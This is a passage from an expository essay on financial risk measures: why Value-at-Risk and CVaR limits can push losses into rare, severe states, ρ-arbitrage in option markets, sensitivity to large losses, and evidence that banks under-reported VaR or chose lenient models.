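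The capital interpretation fits poorly when the losses aren't monetary. For example, a cash reserve can't undo a robot's collision with a person. A coherent measure can still rank plans in such cases, but its value is no longer an amount someone could set aside to make a plan acceptable.

### Two loans

Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. With a tail fraction of 5%, each loan has a VaR of 0, because it defaults in fewer than 5% of cases. But the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100.

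| Tail fraction 5% | One loan | Sum of the two separate figures | Both loans together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |
| Average of all costs at or above VaR | 4 | 8 | 102.0 |

One loan's CVaR is 80 because the loan defaults, losing 100, in four fifths of the worst 5% of cases. For the pair, both loans default in 0.16% of cases, losing 200. The rest of the worst 5%, or 4.84% of all cases, consists of single defaults that lose 100. The pair's CVaR is therefore (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2, well below 160, the sum of the two loans' separate CVaRs.

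The error from adding VaRs can be much larger. With 100 such loans, the separate VaRs still add up to 0, but the VaR of the whole portfolio is 700.

The failure of subadditivity can also displace harm. Suppose a lender with 200 to lend would, without any limit, lend 100 to each of two borrowers. A supervisor then caps VaR at 50. Dividing the money gives a VaR of 100, which exceeds the cap, but lending all 200 to one borrower gives a VaR of 0, which meets it. The expected loss is 8 under either plan, yet the chance of losing the full 200 rises 25-fold, from 0.16% to 4%. A CVaR limit of at least 103.2 but below 160 would have allowed the divided plan and ruled out the concentrated one.

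Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. *Subadditivity Re–Examined* uses theory and simulations to show that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. Part of the explanation is that VaR is subadditive for normally distributed costs at any tail fraction up to 50%. Föllmer and Weber note that this extends to elliptical distributions, a wider family that includes some with fatter tails.

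This is more reassuring for someone measuring the risk of a typical portfolio than for someone limiting an optimizer. A lender maximizing return under a VaR limit has reason to seek the unusual cases, such as a loan whose default probability is slightly below the tail fraction. Evidence about typical portfolios doesn't show how often an optimizer would find such cases.

### Costs exactly at the cutoff

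The last row of the loan table shows that the looser definition of CVaR, the simple average of all costs at or above VaR, fails subadditivity too. It gives 4 for each loan but 102 for the pair.

Acerbi and Tasche avoid the problem by counting only part of the probability of the outcome at the cutoff where necessary. They prove that the resulting measure is coherent for any distribution with a finite expected loss. If the loss distribution is continuous, no single loss has positive probability, so the two versions agree.

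Authors sometimes use the same name for different versions of a measure. In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, Acerbi (2001) used "CVaR" for the simple average and warned that it was not coherent in general. Acerbi and Tasche used "CVaR" for the corrected version. Basak and Shapiro described the simple average as a leading example of a coherent measure. Acerbi and Tasche attributed some of the confusion to a misleading passage in a 1997 article by Artzner and colleagues.

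The careful definition also avoids the jumps that VaR makes when the tail fraction changes. As the tail fraction shrinks from 5% to 4%, one loan's CVaR rises smoothly from 80 to 100. If a loan's default probability is exactly 5%, the usual sample estimate of VaR at that level keeps switching between 0 and 100, however much data a lender collects. The average of the worst 5% of the sample converges to the true CVaR of 100.

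### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

CVaR can also be written as the answer to a different question: how high could the expected cost be if the true probabilities were somewhat worse than the stated ones? Let outcome i have cost zᵢ and probability pᵢ. Then:

CVaR(Z) = max over q of Σ qᵢzᵢ, subject to Σ qᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/ε

In its dual form, CVaR is the largest expected loss under any new probabilities q that add up to 1 and raise no original probability by more than a factor of 1/ε. This maximum comes from giving the worst outcome as much probability as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1.

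With a tail fraction of 5%, each outcome's probability can be multiplied by at most 20. For the two loans, the probability that both default rises from 0.16% to 3.2%. The remaining 96.8% goes to the outcomes with one default, whose probability rises by a factor of only 12.6. The expected cost under these probabilities is 0.032 × 200 + 0.968 × 100 = 103.2, as before.

The dual form makes subadditivity easy to prove. Let q be the worst permitted set of probabilities for the combined cost X + Y. The expected value of X + Y under q is the expected value of X under q plus that of Y under q. Neither part can exceed its own CVaR, because each CVaR is a maximum over all permitted sets of probabilities, including q. So CVaR(X + Y) ≤ CVaR(X) + CVaR(Y). The sum of the separate CVaRs can be larger because each may use a different set of probabilities. Each loan's worst case puts 80% on that loan's default,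 and no single permitted set can do this for both loans.

Föllmer and Weber describe how the same form extends beyond CVaR. Under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure is the highest expected cost over some set of probability models. A convex measure also takes a worst case over models, but first subtracts a penalty from each model's expected cost, so that less plausible models count for less. A supervisor could build the set from stress scenarios, because neither form has to start from a single agreed distribution.

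For CVaR, the set has a definite limit. *Distortion Risk Measures* (Amarante and Liebrich, 2023) gives the function that CVaR applies to probabilities. In terms of the tail fraction ε, this function is min(x/ε, 1), so an event with probability x counts as if its probability were at most x/ε. With a tail fraction of 1%, a 1 in 100,000 event counts as if it had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance.

### Spectral risk measures

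CVaR gives equal weight to every part of the worst ε of outcomes and none to the rest. Acerbi studied a wider family, spectral risk measures, which let the weight vary:

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ φ(p) VaRₚ(Z) dp

Here VaRₚ is VaR at tail fraction p, so a small p means a very bad outcome, and φ(p) is the weight on that outcome. Acerbi proved that such a measure is coherent if and only if φ is never negative, never gives a milder outcome more weight than a worse one, and totals 1.

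An example with two equally likely outcomes shows why the weights must not fall as outcomes get worse. Suppose activity X produces a loss of 30 in the first outcome and 10 in the second, while activity Y produces losses of 5 and 15. A measure gives weight 0.3 to the worse outcome and 0.7 to the milder one. X has a risk of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16, and Y has a risk of 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8, for a sum of 24. Together they produce losses of 35 and 25, which give a risk of 28. The combined risk exceeds the sum, even though the activities partly offset each other, because Y's loss of 15 now falls in the combination's milder outcome, where it receives more weight. If the weights are swapped, the separate risks add up to 36 and the combined risk is 32.

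VaR puts all its weight at p = ε and none on anything worse, which is an extreme violation of Acerbi's rule. CVaR has a constant weight of 1/ε up to ε and zero beyond. Setting φ(p) = 1 everywhere gives the ordinary expected cost. A supervisor who wants extra weight on very rare events can mix CVaRs at several tail fractions, and the mixture is still coherent.

Acerbi found no purely financial reason to prefer one permitted φ to another and left the choice to the investor's attitude to risk. The paper also gives a version for samples, which ranks N observed costs from worst to best and gives them decreasing weights. It is coherent for any N, so an estimate from a very small sample can be coherent and still miss rare disasters.

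### What coherence does not promise

Expected cost and the largest possible cost are both coherent, so the four axioms allow a measure that gives the tail no extra weight as well as one that depends only on the tail. Expected cost also lets large gains cancel large losses. A venture with a 1% chance of losing 900, a 1% chance of gaining 1,000 and otherwise no gain or loss has an expected cost of −1, although its CVaR over the worst 1% is 900. Amarante and Liebrich examine a further condition, prudence, which limits this kind of offsetting. VaR and CVaR satisfy it but expected cost doesn't, so prudence and coherence are separate requirements.

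Acerbi and Tasche cite a theorem by Freddy Delbaen which implies that CVaR is the smallest, and therefore least strict, coherent measure that depends only on the cost distribution and never falls below VaR. This result requires the set of possible states to be rich enough.

The axioms compare the risk numbers assigned to given activities. They include no optimizer and no limit, so they can't show which activity someone will choose under a limit. Basak and Shapiro drew this distinction when they contrasted their "endogenous losses–based criticism" of VaR, which concerns losses that result from the investor's choices, with the objection that VaR fails subadditivity when someone combines portfolios. Their investor has only one portfolio, and the VaR limit still makes the worst losses larger. Their alternative limit prevents this even though it is not coherent.

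Limiting a coherent risk measure can also displace harm. Suppose a company maximizes profit after expected accident costs and must choose between two machines. One earns 2 per period and has a 4% chance of an accident that costs 10. The other earns 1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that costs 5,000. Without a limit, the company prefers the first machine, which has an expected profit of 1.6, compared with 0.95 for the second. The CVaR of accident costs over the worst 1% of outcomes is 10 for the first machine and 5 for the second, so a CVaR limit of 8 makes the company switch. The limit cuts the expected accident cost from 0.4 to 0.05 but creates a chance of losing 5,000.

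How severe can a rare event be under a CVaR limit? If costs are never negative, there is an exact answer. An event with probability x ≤ ε and cost c contributes cx/ε to CVaR, so a limit of d requires c ≤ dε/x. With a limit of 10 over the worst 1%:

| Probability of the event | Largest cost that the limit allows |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000,000 |

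A VaR limit sets no maximum loss in any of these rows. The CVaR limit sets one for each probability, but that maximum grows without bound as the event becomes rarer. The probability multiplied by the loss still can't exceed dε, which is 0.1 here. If some outcomes are gains, this bound can fail too, because gains elsewhere in the worst 1% may offset the loss.

Choosing a different φ changes how fast the maximum grows but can't stop it from growing. The worst fraction x of outcomes receives a total weight equal to the area under φ from 0 to x, and this area shrinks to zero as x does, however steeply φ rises. A loss of any size can therefore satisfy the limit if it is rare enough. A measure can avoid this by giving a fixed weight w to the largest possible cost. If no costs are negative, a limit of d then caps every loss at d/w, but using such a measure requires knowing the largest possible cost.

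## When limits on the average tail loss also fail

A CVaR limit permits a loss of any size if the loss is rare enough. Basak and Shapiro's investor would mostly avoid such losses, because each extra unit of loss hurts them more than the one before. Some traders, however, hardly care whether a very large loss becomes ten times larger. Armstrong and Brigo (2017) proved in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* that, in an idealized market, a CVaR limit does not reduce the highest expected utility such a trader can reach.

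### Traders who stop caring about larger losses

In experiments, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to seek it when they stand to lose. They described this pattern with an S-shaped utility function, in which each extra unit of gain adds less utility than the one before and each extra unit of loss subtracts less. In a common version, a gain of g has utility g^γ and a loss of c has utility −λc^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and λ sets the weight of losses against gains. If γ is one half, a loss 100 times as large lowers utility only ten times as much.

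Limited liability can produce similar preferences in a perfectly rational person. A trader gets fired whether the loss is one billion or ten billion. Armstrong and Brigo argue that a trader's utility should depend on pay rather than on the portfolio's result, and that apparently reckless bets then make sense. The same applies to the owners of a company with limited liability.

Limited liability is probably the firmer basis for the argument. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, note that more recent experiments have challenged the idea that people seek risk when losses are large.

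Armstrong and Brigo cover both cases with one definition. A utility function u is risk-seeking in the left tail if, for every sufficiently large loss c,

u(−c) > −b × c^η

for some constants b > 0 and η between 0 and 1. The pain of a loss may keep growing, but more slowly than the loss itself.

### Selling insurance against the rarest states

Armstrong and Brigo's Theorem 4.1 assumes, as Basak and Shapiro did, that traders can buy or sell a claim on any state of the market. It has two conditions:

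- The trader's utility is risk-seeking in the left tail.
- The price per unit of probability, ξ, grows without bound in ever rarer bad states.

With or without a CVaR limit, the highest expected utility is then the upper bound of the utility function, which may be infinite. The result also holds for VaR limits, because any plan that meets a CVaR limit meets the same limit on VaR.

The proof constructs a plan that passes the limit. To keep the arithmetic short, take an interest rate of zero and a trader with no starting money. The trader picks a set of bad states with total probability x, far smaller than the tail fraction ε, and plans to lose c in those states and gain k in all others. The worst ε of outcomes then contains the loss, with probability x, and gains of k, with probability ε − x:

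CVaR = (xc − (ε − x)k) / ε

If the trader makes the loss as large as a limit of d allows, then x(c + k) = ε(k + d).

To carry out the plan, the trader buys a sure payment of k and sells claims that pay c + k in the chosen states. The sure payment costs k. Let s be the average price per unit of probability in those states. The claims bring in s × x(c + k), which equals sε(k + d), so the plan pays for itself if

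k ≤ sε(k + d)

With a limit of 10 over the worst 1% of outcomes, this gives:

| Average price per unit of probability (s) | Largest gain k in all other states |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 10 |
| 90 | 90 |
| 99 | 990 |
| 100 or more | No maximum |

The limit restrains the trader only while buyers pay less than 100 times (1/ε) the probability of the states they insure against. The price condition guarantees that the price of insuring against some states reaches this threshold.

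The trader still has to live with the chance of losing c. Because c is less than ε(k + d)/x, the loss lowers expected utility by at most

b × (ε(k + d))^η × x^(1 − η)

which shrinks to zero as x does. Suppose the utility of a loss is minus its square root and ε(k + d) is 1. If x is 1 in 10,000, the loss is about 10,000 and lowers expected utility by 0.01. If x is 1 in 100 million, the loss is about 100 million and lowers expected utility by only 0.0001. The trader can therefore come as close as desired to a certain gain of k, for any k. No plan is the best one, because a rarer and larger loss always improves on it.

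If η were above 1, so that disutility grew faster than the loss, the same term would grow without bound as x shrank. Armstrong and Brigo therefore propose limits based on a concave utility function.

### How rare the losses have to be

The theorem shows that a CVaR limit can allow harm, but it doesn't show that the limit shifts harm elsewhere. It compares the utility a trader can reach with and without the limit, but not the losses. A trader with no limit has the same reason to insure others against very rare states, because the trader is less likely to lose the gain when failure is rarer.

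The trader must also be able to promise payments of any size. The life insurer that Nguyen and Stadje studied also had limited liability, but its assets could not fall below zero, and a VaR limit made its policyholders better off. If buyers demanded full collateral, the largest possible loss would be fixed. Claims on ever rarer states would then bring in less and less money, so the proof would fail.

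Both of the theorem's market assumptions hold in the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, whenever stocks are expected to earn more than the interest rate. But the states the theorem relies on can be extremely rare. With Basak and Shapiro's market price of risk of 0.4 and a one-year horizon, the states in which protection costs at least 100 times its probability together have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³². To gain 1 in every other state, a trader under a 1% limit would have to risk losing more than 10²⁹, and no buyer would believe a promise to pay that much.

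These figures depend heavily on the horizon. Over ten years, with the same market price of risk, states that expensive have a total probability of about 1 in 100,000, and the trader would have to risk losing about 1,000 units for each unit of gain. A large institution could plausibly promise to pay that much.

Armstrong and Brigo accept that no real market lets people trade claims on every state, and they expect the infinitely bad outcomes in their theorem to be very bad but finite in practice. They add that risk managers who rely on CVaR should be able to name the features of real markets that make it work. One way to look for such features is to check whether actual prices ever exceed the 1/ε threshold.

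### Bets that lower measured risk

Suppose a crash has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the price per unit of probability is 150. A claim that pays 100,000 in the crash then sells for 150. A trader who sells it and keeps the cash gains 150 if there is no crash and loses 99,850 if there is one. The trader's CVaR over the worst 1% is 0.001 × 99,850 − 0.999 × 150 = −50, so selling the claim reduces measured risk. If the price per unit of probability were 50, the claim would sell for 50 and the trader's CVaR would be +50.

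A promise to pay c with probability x adds cx/ε to CVaR, and the premium subtracts cxξ. The sale therefore reduces measured risk whenever ξ is above 1/ε.

Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, call this kind of position a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ is the risk measure. Its price and measured risk are both zero or negative, and it has some chance of a gain. Unlike an ordinary arbitrage, it can also lose money.

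Positive homogeneity turns one such position into an unlimited supply. If a trader already holds Y and adds λ units of a ρ-arbitrage X, then

ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y)

The first step uses subadditivity and positive homogeneity, and the second uses ρ(X) ≤ 0. The trader's measured risk never rises, however large λ becomes. The bet described earlier, which gains 1 except for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 900, can also be scaled up without raising measured risk if it costs nothing to enter.

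Armstrong and Brigo call a limit ineffective if a risk-neutral trader with limited liability can reach any expected gain while obeying it, whatever the budget. They prove that a limit on a coherent risk measure is ineffective exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage. The proof assumes that traders can buy and sell any quantity at quoted prices. It allows for a gap between buying and selling prices, but not for large orders that move the price.

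Some traders with S-shaped utility would stop scaling up the same bet. Armstrong and Brigo prove that expected utility grows without bound if the exponent for losses is smaller than the exponent for gains and the bet's expected loss is finite. If the exponent for losses is larger, Herdegen and colleagues show that the trader rejects any bet with a chance of loss once it is big enough. Such a trader could still exploit the market in Theorem 4.1, where losses become rarer as they grow.

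Positive homogeneity appeals to regulators because it lets them set limits in proportion to an institution's size, which appears to treat large and small institutions alike. Armstrong and Brigo reply that large institutions should be better at managing risk and can reasonably face stricter limits relative to their size. They recommend convex measures, as Föllmer and Schied did for a different reason.

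### When a market admits such bets

Herdegen and Khan (2021), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, study investors who want a high expected return and a low risk number. They call a portfolio efficient if no other is at least as good on both counts and better on one. They define ρ-arbitrage as the case where no efficient portfolio exists, and call it strong if every portfolio can be beaten on both counts at once. A trader doesn't need limited liability to want a ρ-arbitrage. Selling the crash claim for 150 costs only 1 on average, so even a risk-neutral seller who bore the whole loss would want to sell as many as possible.

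This never happens when investors measure risk by standard deviation, because a larger risky position always has a larger standard deviation. But expected gains lower a translation-invariant measure, so a large enough expected gain can make the measured risk negative.

Herdegen and Khan prove that a risk measure rules out ρ-arbitrage in every market only if it is as strict as the worst-case measure, which counts just the largest possible loss. For a measure such as CVaR, the proof starts with a position whose risk number is lower than its largest possible loss, then adds a sure gain that lies between the two. The new position has a negative risk number but can still lose money. Because CVaR is never below the expected loss, the position also has a positive expected return. If it is the only risky asset, the market contains no ordinary arbitrage, but investors can scale the position up without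 limit. The proof doesn't show that real markets are like this one.

Herdegen and Khan give an exact condition for CVaR in terms of pricing probabilities. These are adjusted probabilities under which every asset earns the interest rate on average. A market has no ρ-arbitrage for CVaR if and only if some set of pricing probabilities gives every possible state a positive probability and multiplies no state's true probability by 1/ε or more. This limit is 100 for a tail fraction of 1% and 40 for the 2.5% in the Basel rules.

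The dual form of CVaR helps explain this. It defines CVaR as the largest average loss under any probabilities that are at most 1/ε times the true ones. A position that costs nothing to enter has an average loss of zero under the pricing probabilities, so if those are within the limit, the position's CVaR can't be below zero.

When returns are normally distributed, the condition depends only on the market's highest Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's expected return above the interest rate divided by its standard deviation:

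| Tail fraction | Sharpe ratio at which a VaR limit fails | Sharpe ratio at which a CVaR limit fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 2.5% | 1.96 | 2.34 |

Armstrong and Brigo consider a ratio of 2.67 unrealistic for investments of a year or less. A CVaR limit should therefore restrain an investor who can hold only ordinary stocks with roughly normal returns. It is less clear that the limit restrains a trader who can use options to sell protection against particular states.

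### Tests with real option prices

Armstrong and Brigo looked for ρ-arbitrage in options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For each trading day in the week of February 10, 2014, they collected the buying and selling prices of all exchange-traded options that expired on March 22. They considered only portfolios bought once and held to expiry. Among those that cost nothing or less, they searched for the one with the lowest CVaR. They repeated the search at different tail fractions to find the smallest one at which a ρ-arbitrage existed.

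Armstrong and Brigo took the prices from the market but had to choose the probabilities themselves, so they tried two models. One was a GARCH model, in which large price moves make further large moves more likely for a while. They fitted it to past returns and ran two simulations of a million outcomes each. The other was a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions, fitted to the option prices.

| Date | GARCH, first run | GARCH, second run | Mixture |
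|---|---|---|---|
| February 10 | < 0.01% | 0.19% | < 0.01% |
| February 11 | 0.29% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| February 12 | 0.33% | 0.39% | < 0.01% |
| February 13 | < 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| February 14 | 0.26% | < 0.30% | < 0.01% |

CVaR falls as the tail fraction grows, so a ρ-arbitrage at one tail fraction is also a ρ-arbitrage at any larger one. By these calculations, a CVaR limit at 1% or 2.5% would have been ineffective on all five days under both models. The result therefore doesn't depend on people being able to trade every claim, or on trading without transaction costs.

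It depends heavily on the probabilities. Even the two GARCH runs, which use the same model and prices, give thresholds that differ by a factor of more than ten on two of the days. A million simulated outcomes contain only about 100 in the worst 0.01%, so chance strongly affects the estimate.

The mixture results are also odd because Armstrong and Brigo fitted that model to the option prices. Its probabilities should therefore be close to the pricing probabilities, and no state should look 100 times too expensive. They used the model to see whether ρ-arbitrage would persist when the two sets of probabilities were very close, not as a realistic forecast. A plausible explanation is that the model fits poorly in the far tail. If it gives a crash almost no probability, even a small price for protection against that crash makes the ratio of price to probability very large.

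In that case, some of these bets may look safe only because the model underestimates the chance of a crash. This would still be a problem for a risk manager, who has to calculate CVaR from some model and would approve the trade. The manager would then be tolerating harm that is partly unseen.

The tests also assume that a trader could sell any number of options at the quoted prices, but large sales would push those prices down. The tests cover only one week in one market, and they show that the prices would have permitted such bets but don't show whether anyone made them.

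### Sensitivity to large losses

CVaR lacks a property that Herdegen, Khan and Munari call sensitivity to large losses. A risk measure ρ has this property if every position X with some chance of a loss has positive risk once it is scaled up enough. That is, ρ(λX) > 0 for every λ above some level, which may depend on X.

Under a positively homogeneous measure, changing the size of a position never changes the sign of its risk. Such a measure can therefore be sensitive to large losses only if it also rejects every small position with any chance of a loss. Herdegen and colleagues prove that, among measures that are both positively homogeneous and translation invariant, only the worst-case measure does this for all positions, and a bank held to that measure could make almost no loans.

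CVaR lacks the property because gains can offset losses within the worst ε of outcomes, as they do in the bet with a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 900. But CVaR does have the property for some classes of positions:

| Positions considered | VaR sensitive to large losses? | CVaR sensitive to large losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome is a loss | Yes | Yes |
| No outcome is a gain | No | Yes |
| The average result is zero or a loss | No | Yes |
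| All positions | No | No |

The entries for CVaR follow from the fact that CVaR exceeds the expected loss for any position with an uncertain result. A bet that breaks even or loses money on average therefore has a positive CVaR, which grows in proportion to the bet's size until it exceeds the limit. CVaR also rises if only the loss grows. The trader stays within the limit by making the gain grow along with the loss.

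Whether CVaR is sensitive to large losses in a given market depends on prices. Herdegen and colleagues point out that it is sensitive to them for all the excess returns investors can earn there if and only if the market has no ρ-arbitrage for CVaR.

A supervisor could try to remove the offset by counting only losses. In the example with a price of 150 per unit of probability, a CVaR limit of 10 on losses alone would cap the trader's gain at about 15, whereas the ordinary CVaR limit set no maximum. Many safety limits already count only losses, since reward cannot cancel harm to people.

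Counting only losses doesn't make the limit effective in every market. The trader can still take on an expected loss of up to dε, which is 0.1 here, and concentrate it in ever rarer states. If the price per unit of probability grows without bound, as in Theorem 4.1, so does the income from selling that 0.1 of expected loss. Sensitivity to large losses applies to enlarging a position with fixed probabilities, so it doesn't protect against a switch to a rarer and larger disaster. The proof assumes that buyers pay more and more for protection as disasters get rarer, and a learning agent may have no such source of reward.

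Herdegen and colleagues describe adjusted versions of CVaR that are sensitive to large losses for all positions.

### Enforcing the limit throughout trading

The trader in these results has to meet the risk limit only once, for the final outcome. Cuoco and colleagues found that enforcing a limit continuously reduces a risk-averse trader's exposure. Continuous enforcement can also restrain a trader who barely cares about large losses, but only under certain conditions.

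Consider a trader who can hold only a bond and one stock, with prices that follow the Black–Scholes model. At every moment, a risk manager calculates CVaR for a short period ahead of length Δ, assuming that the trader's position P stays the same. The gain or loss over that period is then normally distributed. With σ for the stock's volatility, m for its expected return above the interest rate, and a tail fraction of 1%, a positive position has approximately

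CVaR = 2.67 × σP√Δ − mPΔ

As long as this rises with P, the limit caps the position. If volatility is 20% a year, m is 8% and the manager looks one day ahead, a limit of 1 million caps the position at about 30 million.

The cap exists only if the stock's Sharpe ratio, m/σ, is below 2.67/√Δ. For a one-day period, this threshold is an annual ratio of about 42, far above that of any real stock. For a one-year period, it is 2.67. Above the threshold, a larger position would reduce measured risk, so the limit would permit positions of any size. Shorter periods and smaller tail fractions raise the threshold, which makes the limit more reliable. The same reasoning applies to VaR, with 2.33 in place of 2.67.

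Capping the position rules out the plan in Theorem 4.1. To create a claim on a narrow set of states by trading only the stock and the bond, the trader has to adjust the position constantly. If the stock price is close to the edge of those states shortly before the horizon, the necessary position grows without bound and exceeds the cap. The cap also restricts the trader's average gain, so the limit on average tail loss now lowers the highest expected utility the trader can reach.

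A limit on the average tail loss doesn't make the trader cautious. A trader who is already losing money still has a reason to hold the largest position allowed, because a recovery matters much more to them than further losses.

The protection disappears if the trader can also deal in options. The trader can then sell a claim that pays out in rare states and expires within the period the manager checks, instead of building one through the stock. In the Black–Scholes model, some states are expensive enough for this claim to pass the CVaR test even over a very short period. By selling a new claim each time the last one expires, the trader meets the limit at every moment and can again reach any expected utility below the upper bound. For such traders, a continuously enforced CVaR limit works only alongside restrictions on the options they may sell.

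## What banks did under Value-at-Risk

The theory so far assumes that someone calculates the risk number correctly and holds the trader to it. Large banks calculate their own VaR with models they partly design, and supervisors use it to set how much capital the banks must hold against trading losses. A bank can therefore lower its VaR by adjusting its model, without changing its positions.

A study of banks may detect some of the following behaviours but not others. A bank misreports if it gives a VaR below its own best estimate. It models leniently if it picks a permitted method that yields a low figure. It displaces harm if its VaR is accurate but the limit leads it to take larger losses beyond the cutoff. Most of the evidence consists of exceptions, the days when a loss exceeds the reported VaR. Too many exceptions mean that the reported VaR was too low, whether through misreporting, lenient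 modelling or honest error. The number of exceptions can't reveal displacement, because an accurate 99% VaR produces on average one exception per 100 days, however large the losses on those days are.

### Under-reporting when capital is scarce

In *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested whether banks report less risk when they are short of capital. Their data covered VaR figures and exception counts for 497 bank-quarters, from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank had to hold about three times its ten-day VaR in capital, and up to four times if it had too many exceptions. Reporting a lower VaR let a bank hold less capital immediately, while any penalty came later. Banks with little equity (the owners' funds, which absorb losses first) had the most to gain from under-reporting, because raising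 new equity cost them more.

With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate 99% VaR should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54, but that average combines two calm periods with a crisis. It was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

The main test compares each bank with its own average and controls for anything that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase of more than twice the sample average. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to a reported VaR about 20% too low, which would reduce the capital required for market risk by a fifth. The estimate is plausible because, if returns are normally distributed, reporting 80% of the true VaR raises the exception rate from 1% of days to about 3.1%, or from 0.63 to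 about 2 exceptions a quarter.

The link was much stronger under stress. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers failed, a fall in equity of the same size went with 4.35 more exceptions. The link was also stronger at banks with large trading operations, and nearly twice as strong at banks whose shares had dropped at least 5% in the previous quarter. At banks with low equity, reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility, which suggests that they chose volatility assumptions that kept the figure down.

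Low equity and a failing model could have a common cause, since a bank that was unprepared for the crisis would both lose money and have many exceptions. To account for this, Begley and colleagues used the penalty rules. A bank avoids extra scrutiny if it has four or fewer exceptions in a year, so a bank just within that limit has a reason to report cautiously. A bank already over the limit has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks with four to eight exceptions over three quarters averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. Among banks with two to seven exceptions, those with four or more averaged 2.48 in the next quarter, and those with two or three averaged 0.50.

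But only 24 observations in this test lie above the line, and a bank that has just had several exceptions is also more likely to have a bad model. Begley and colleagues reply that model quality is unlikely to change abruptly exactly at the line. That is reasonable, but with 24 observations it is hard to distinguish an abrupt change from a steep, steady one.

### Models that adjusted too slowly

Banks certainly made large honest errors in their VaR estimates. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the daily VaR of five large American banks with their daily trading results. The data start in the early 2000s for most of the banks and run through the financial crisis, which O'Brien and Szerszen treat as starting in June 2007.

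| | Before June 2007 | From June 2007, three banks | From June 2007, two banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days when the loss exceeded VaR | Close to 0% at most banks | 2.7% to 4% | 5% and 10% |
| Average VaR as a share of the loss level exceeded on 1% of days | About 200% | 40% to 70% | 30% or less |

Before the crisis, the banks reported about twice as much risk as their results justified, partly because reported trading results included fees and interest, which offset some losses, while VaR covered only changes in the value of positions. During the crisis, the banks reported far too little risk, and the days when losses exceeded VaR came in clusters. With an accurate model, those days would be spread evenly over time.

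Three of the five banks used historical simulation, which applies past market movements to today's positions and calculates VaR from the resulting losses. The banks' data went back about three years on average, so in the summer of 2007 most of their scenarios came from calm markets. They also took about a month on average to add new data. Much of this was unseen harm, because VaR would have reflected the larger losses if the data had contained them.

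O'Brien and Szerszen built alternative estimates using only each bank's past profits and losses. A GARCH model still had too many exceptions in the crisis, but it had fewer than the banks' own models, and its exceptions did not cluster. A simple statistical model could therefore have reacted faster than the banks did. However, the banks' systems could trace risk to particular positions, which a model of total profits cannot do.

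These results weaken one of Begley and colleagues' arguments, that honest error is an unlikely explanation because banks update their models regularly. At two of the five banks, VaR stayed within a narrow range throughout the crisis despite very large losses. Comparing each bank with its own average doesn't rule out honest error either, because these models failed badly only in the crisis. Deliberate under-reporting probably accounts for some of the link between low equity and exceptions, but how much is uncertain.

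### Choosing a lenient model

A bank can report a low VaR without misstating anything, because the rules let it choose among several methods. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) compares the choices that 17 large banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019 with the risk they reported.

Banks can estimate VaR by replaying past market movements or by using Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many scenarios from an estimated model of the market. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported VaR about 10% higher by the most cautious estimate, and had about 57% fewer exceptions in one comparison. Banks can calculate the ten-day VaR used for capital either directly or by multiplying their one-day VaR by the square root of 10. Those that scaled up the one-day figure reported about 13% more risk. Banks can also use more than the minimum one year of history, and those that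 did reported about 50% more risk.

The 50% figure is the least reliable. Only one bank changed the length of its data history during the period, so the estimate compares different banks, which may differ in many other ways. Banks with longer histories also had about 38% more exceptions. Mariathasan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the crisis, when extra data from calm years lowered the banks' Value-at-Risk estimates.

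None of these choices noticeably changed a bank's chance of a penalty. The banks averaged 0.35 exceptions a quarter, while a penalty requires five in a year, or 1.25 a quarter. So outside a crisis, a bank could choose a method that reported less risk and keep the savings.

Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. This agrees with Begley and colleagues' results and suggests how banks might lower the number. However, the paper is inconsistent about the holding period. In its introduction, low-equity banks are less likely to calculate the ten-day figure directly, but in its results section they are less likely to scale up the one-day figure, which is the opposite. The evidence on simulation methods and length of data doesn't have this problem.

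*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) counts 252 model revisions that the same 17 banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019, of which 146 lowered capital requirements. Among the 11 banks that published amounts from late 2013, revisions that lowered requirements cut them by more than $125 million a quarter on average, while revisions that raised requirements added just over $50 million. The capital added as a penalty for exceptions averaged at least $11 million a quarter across the sample.

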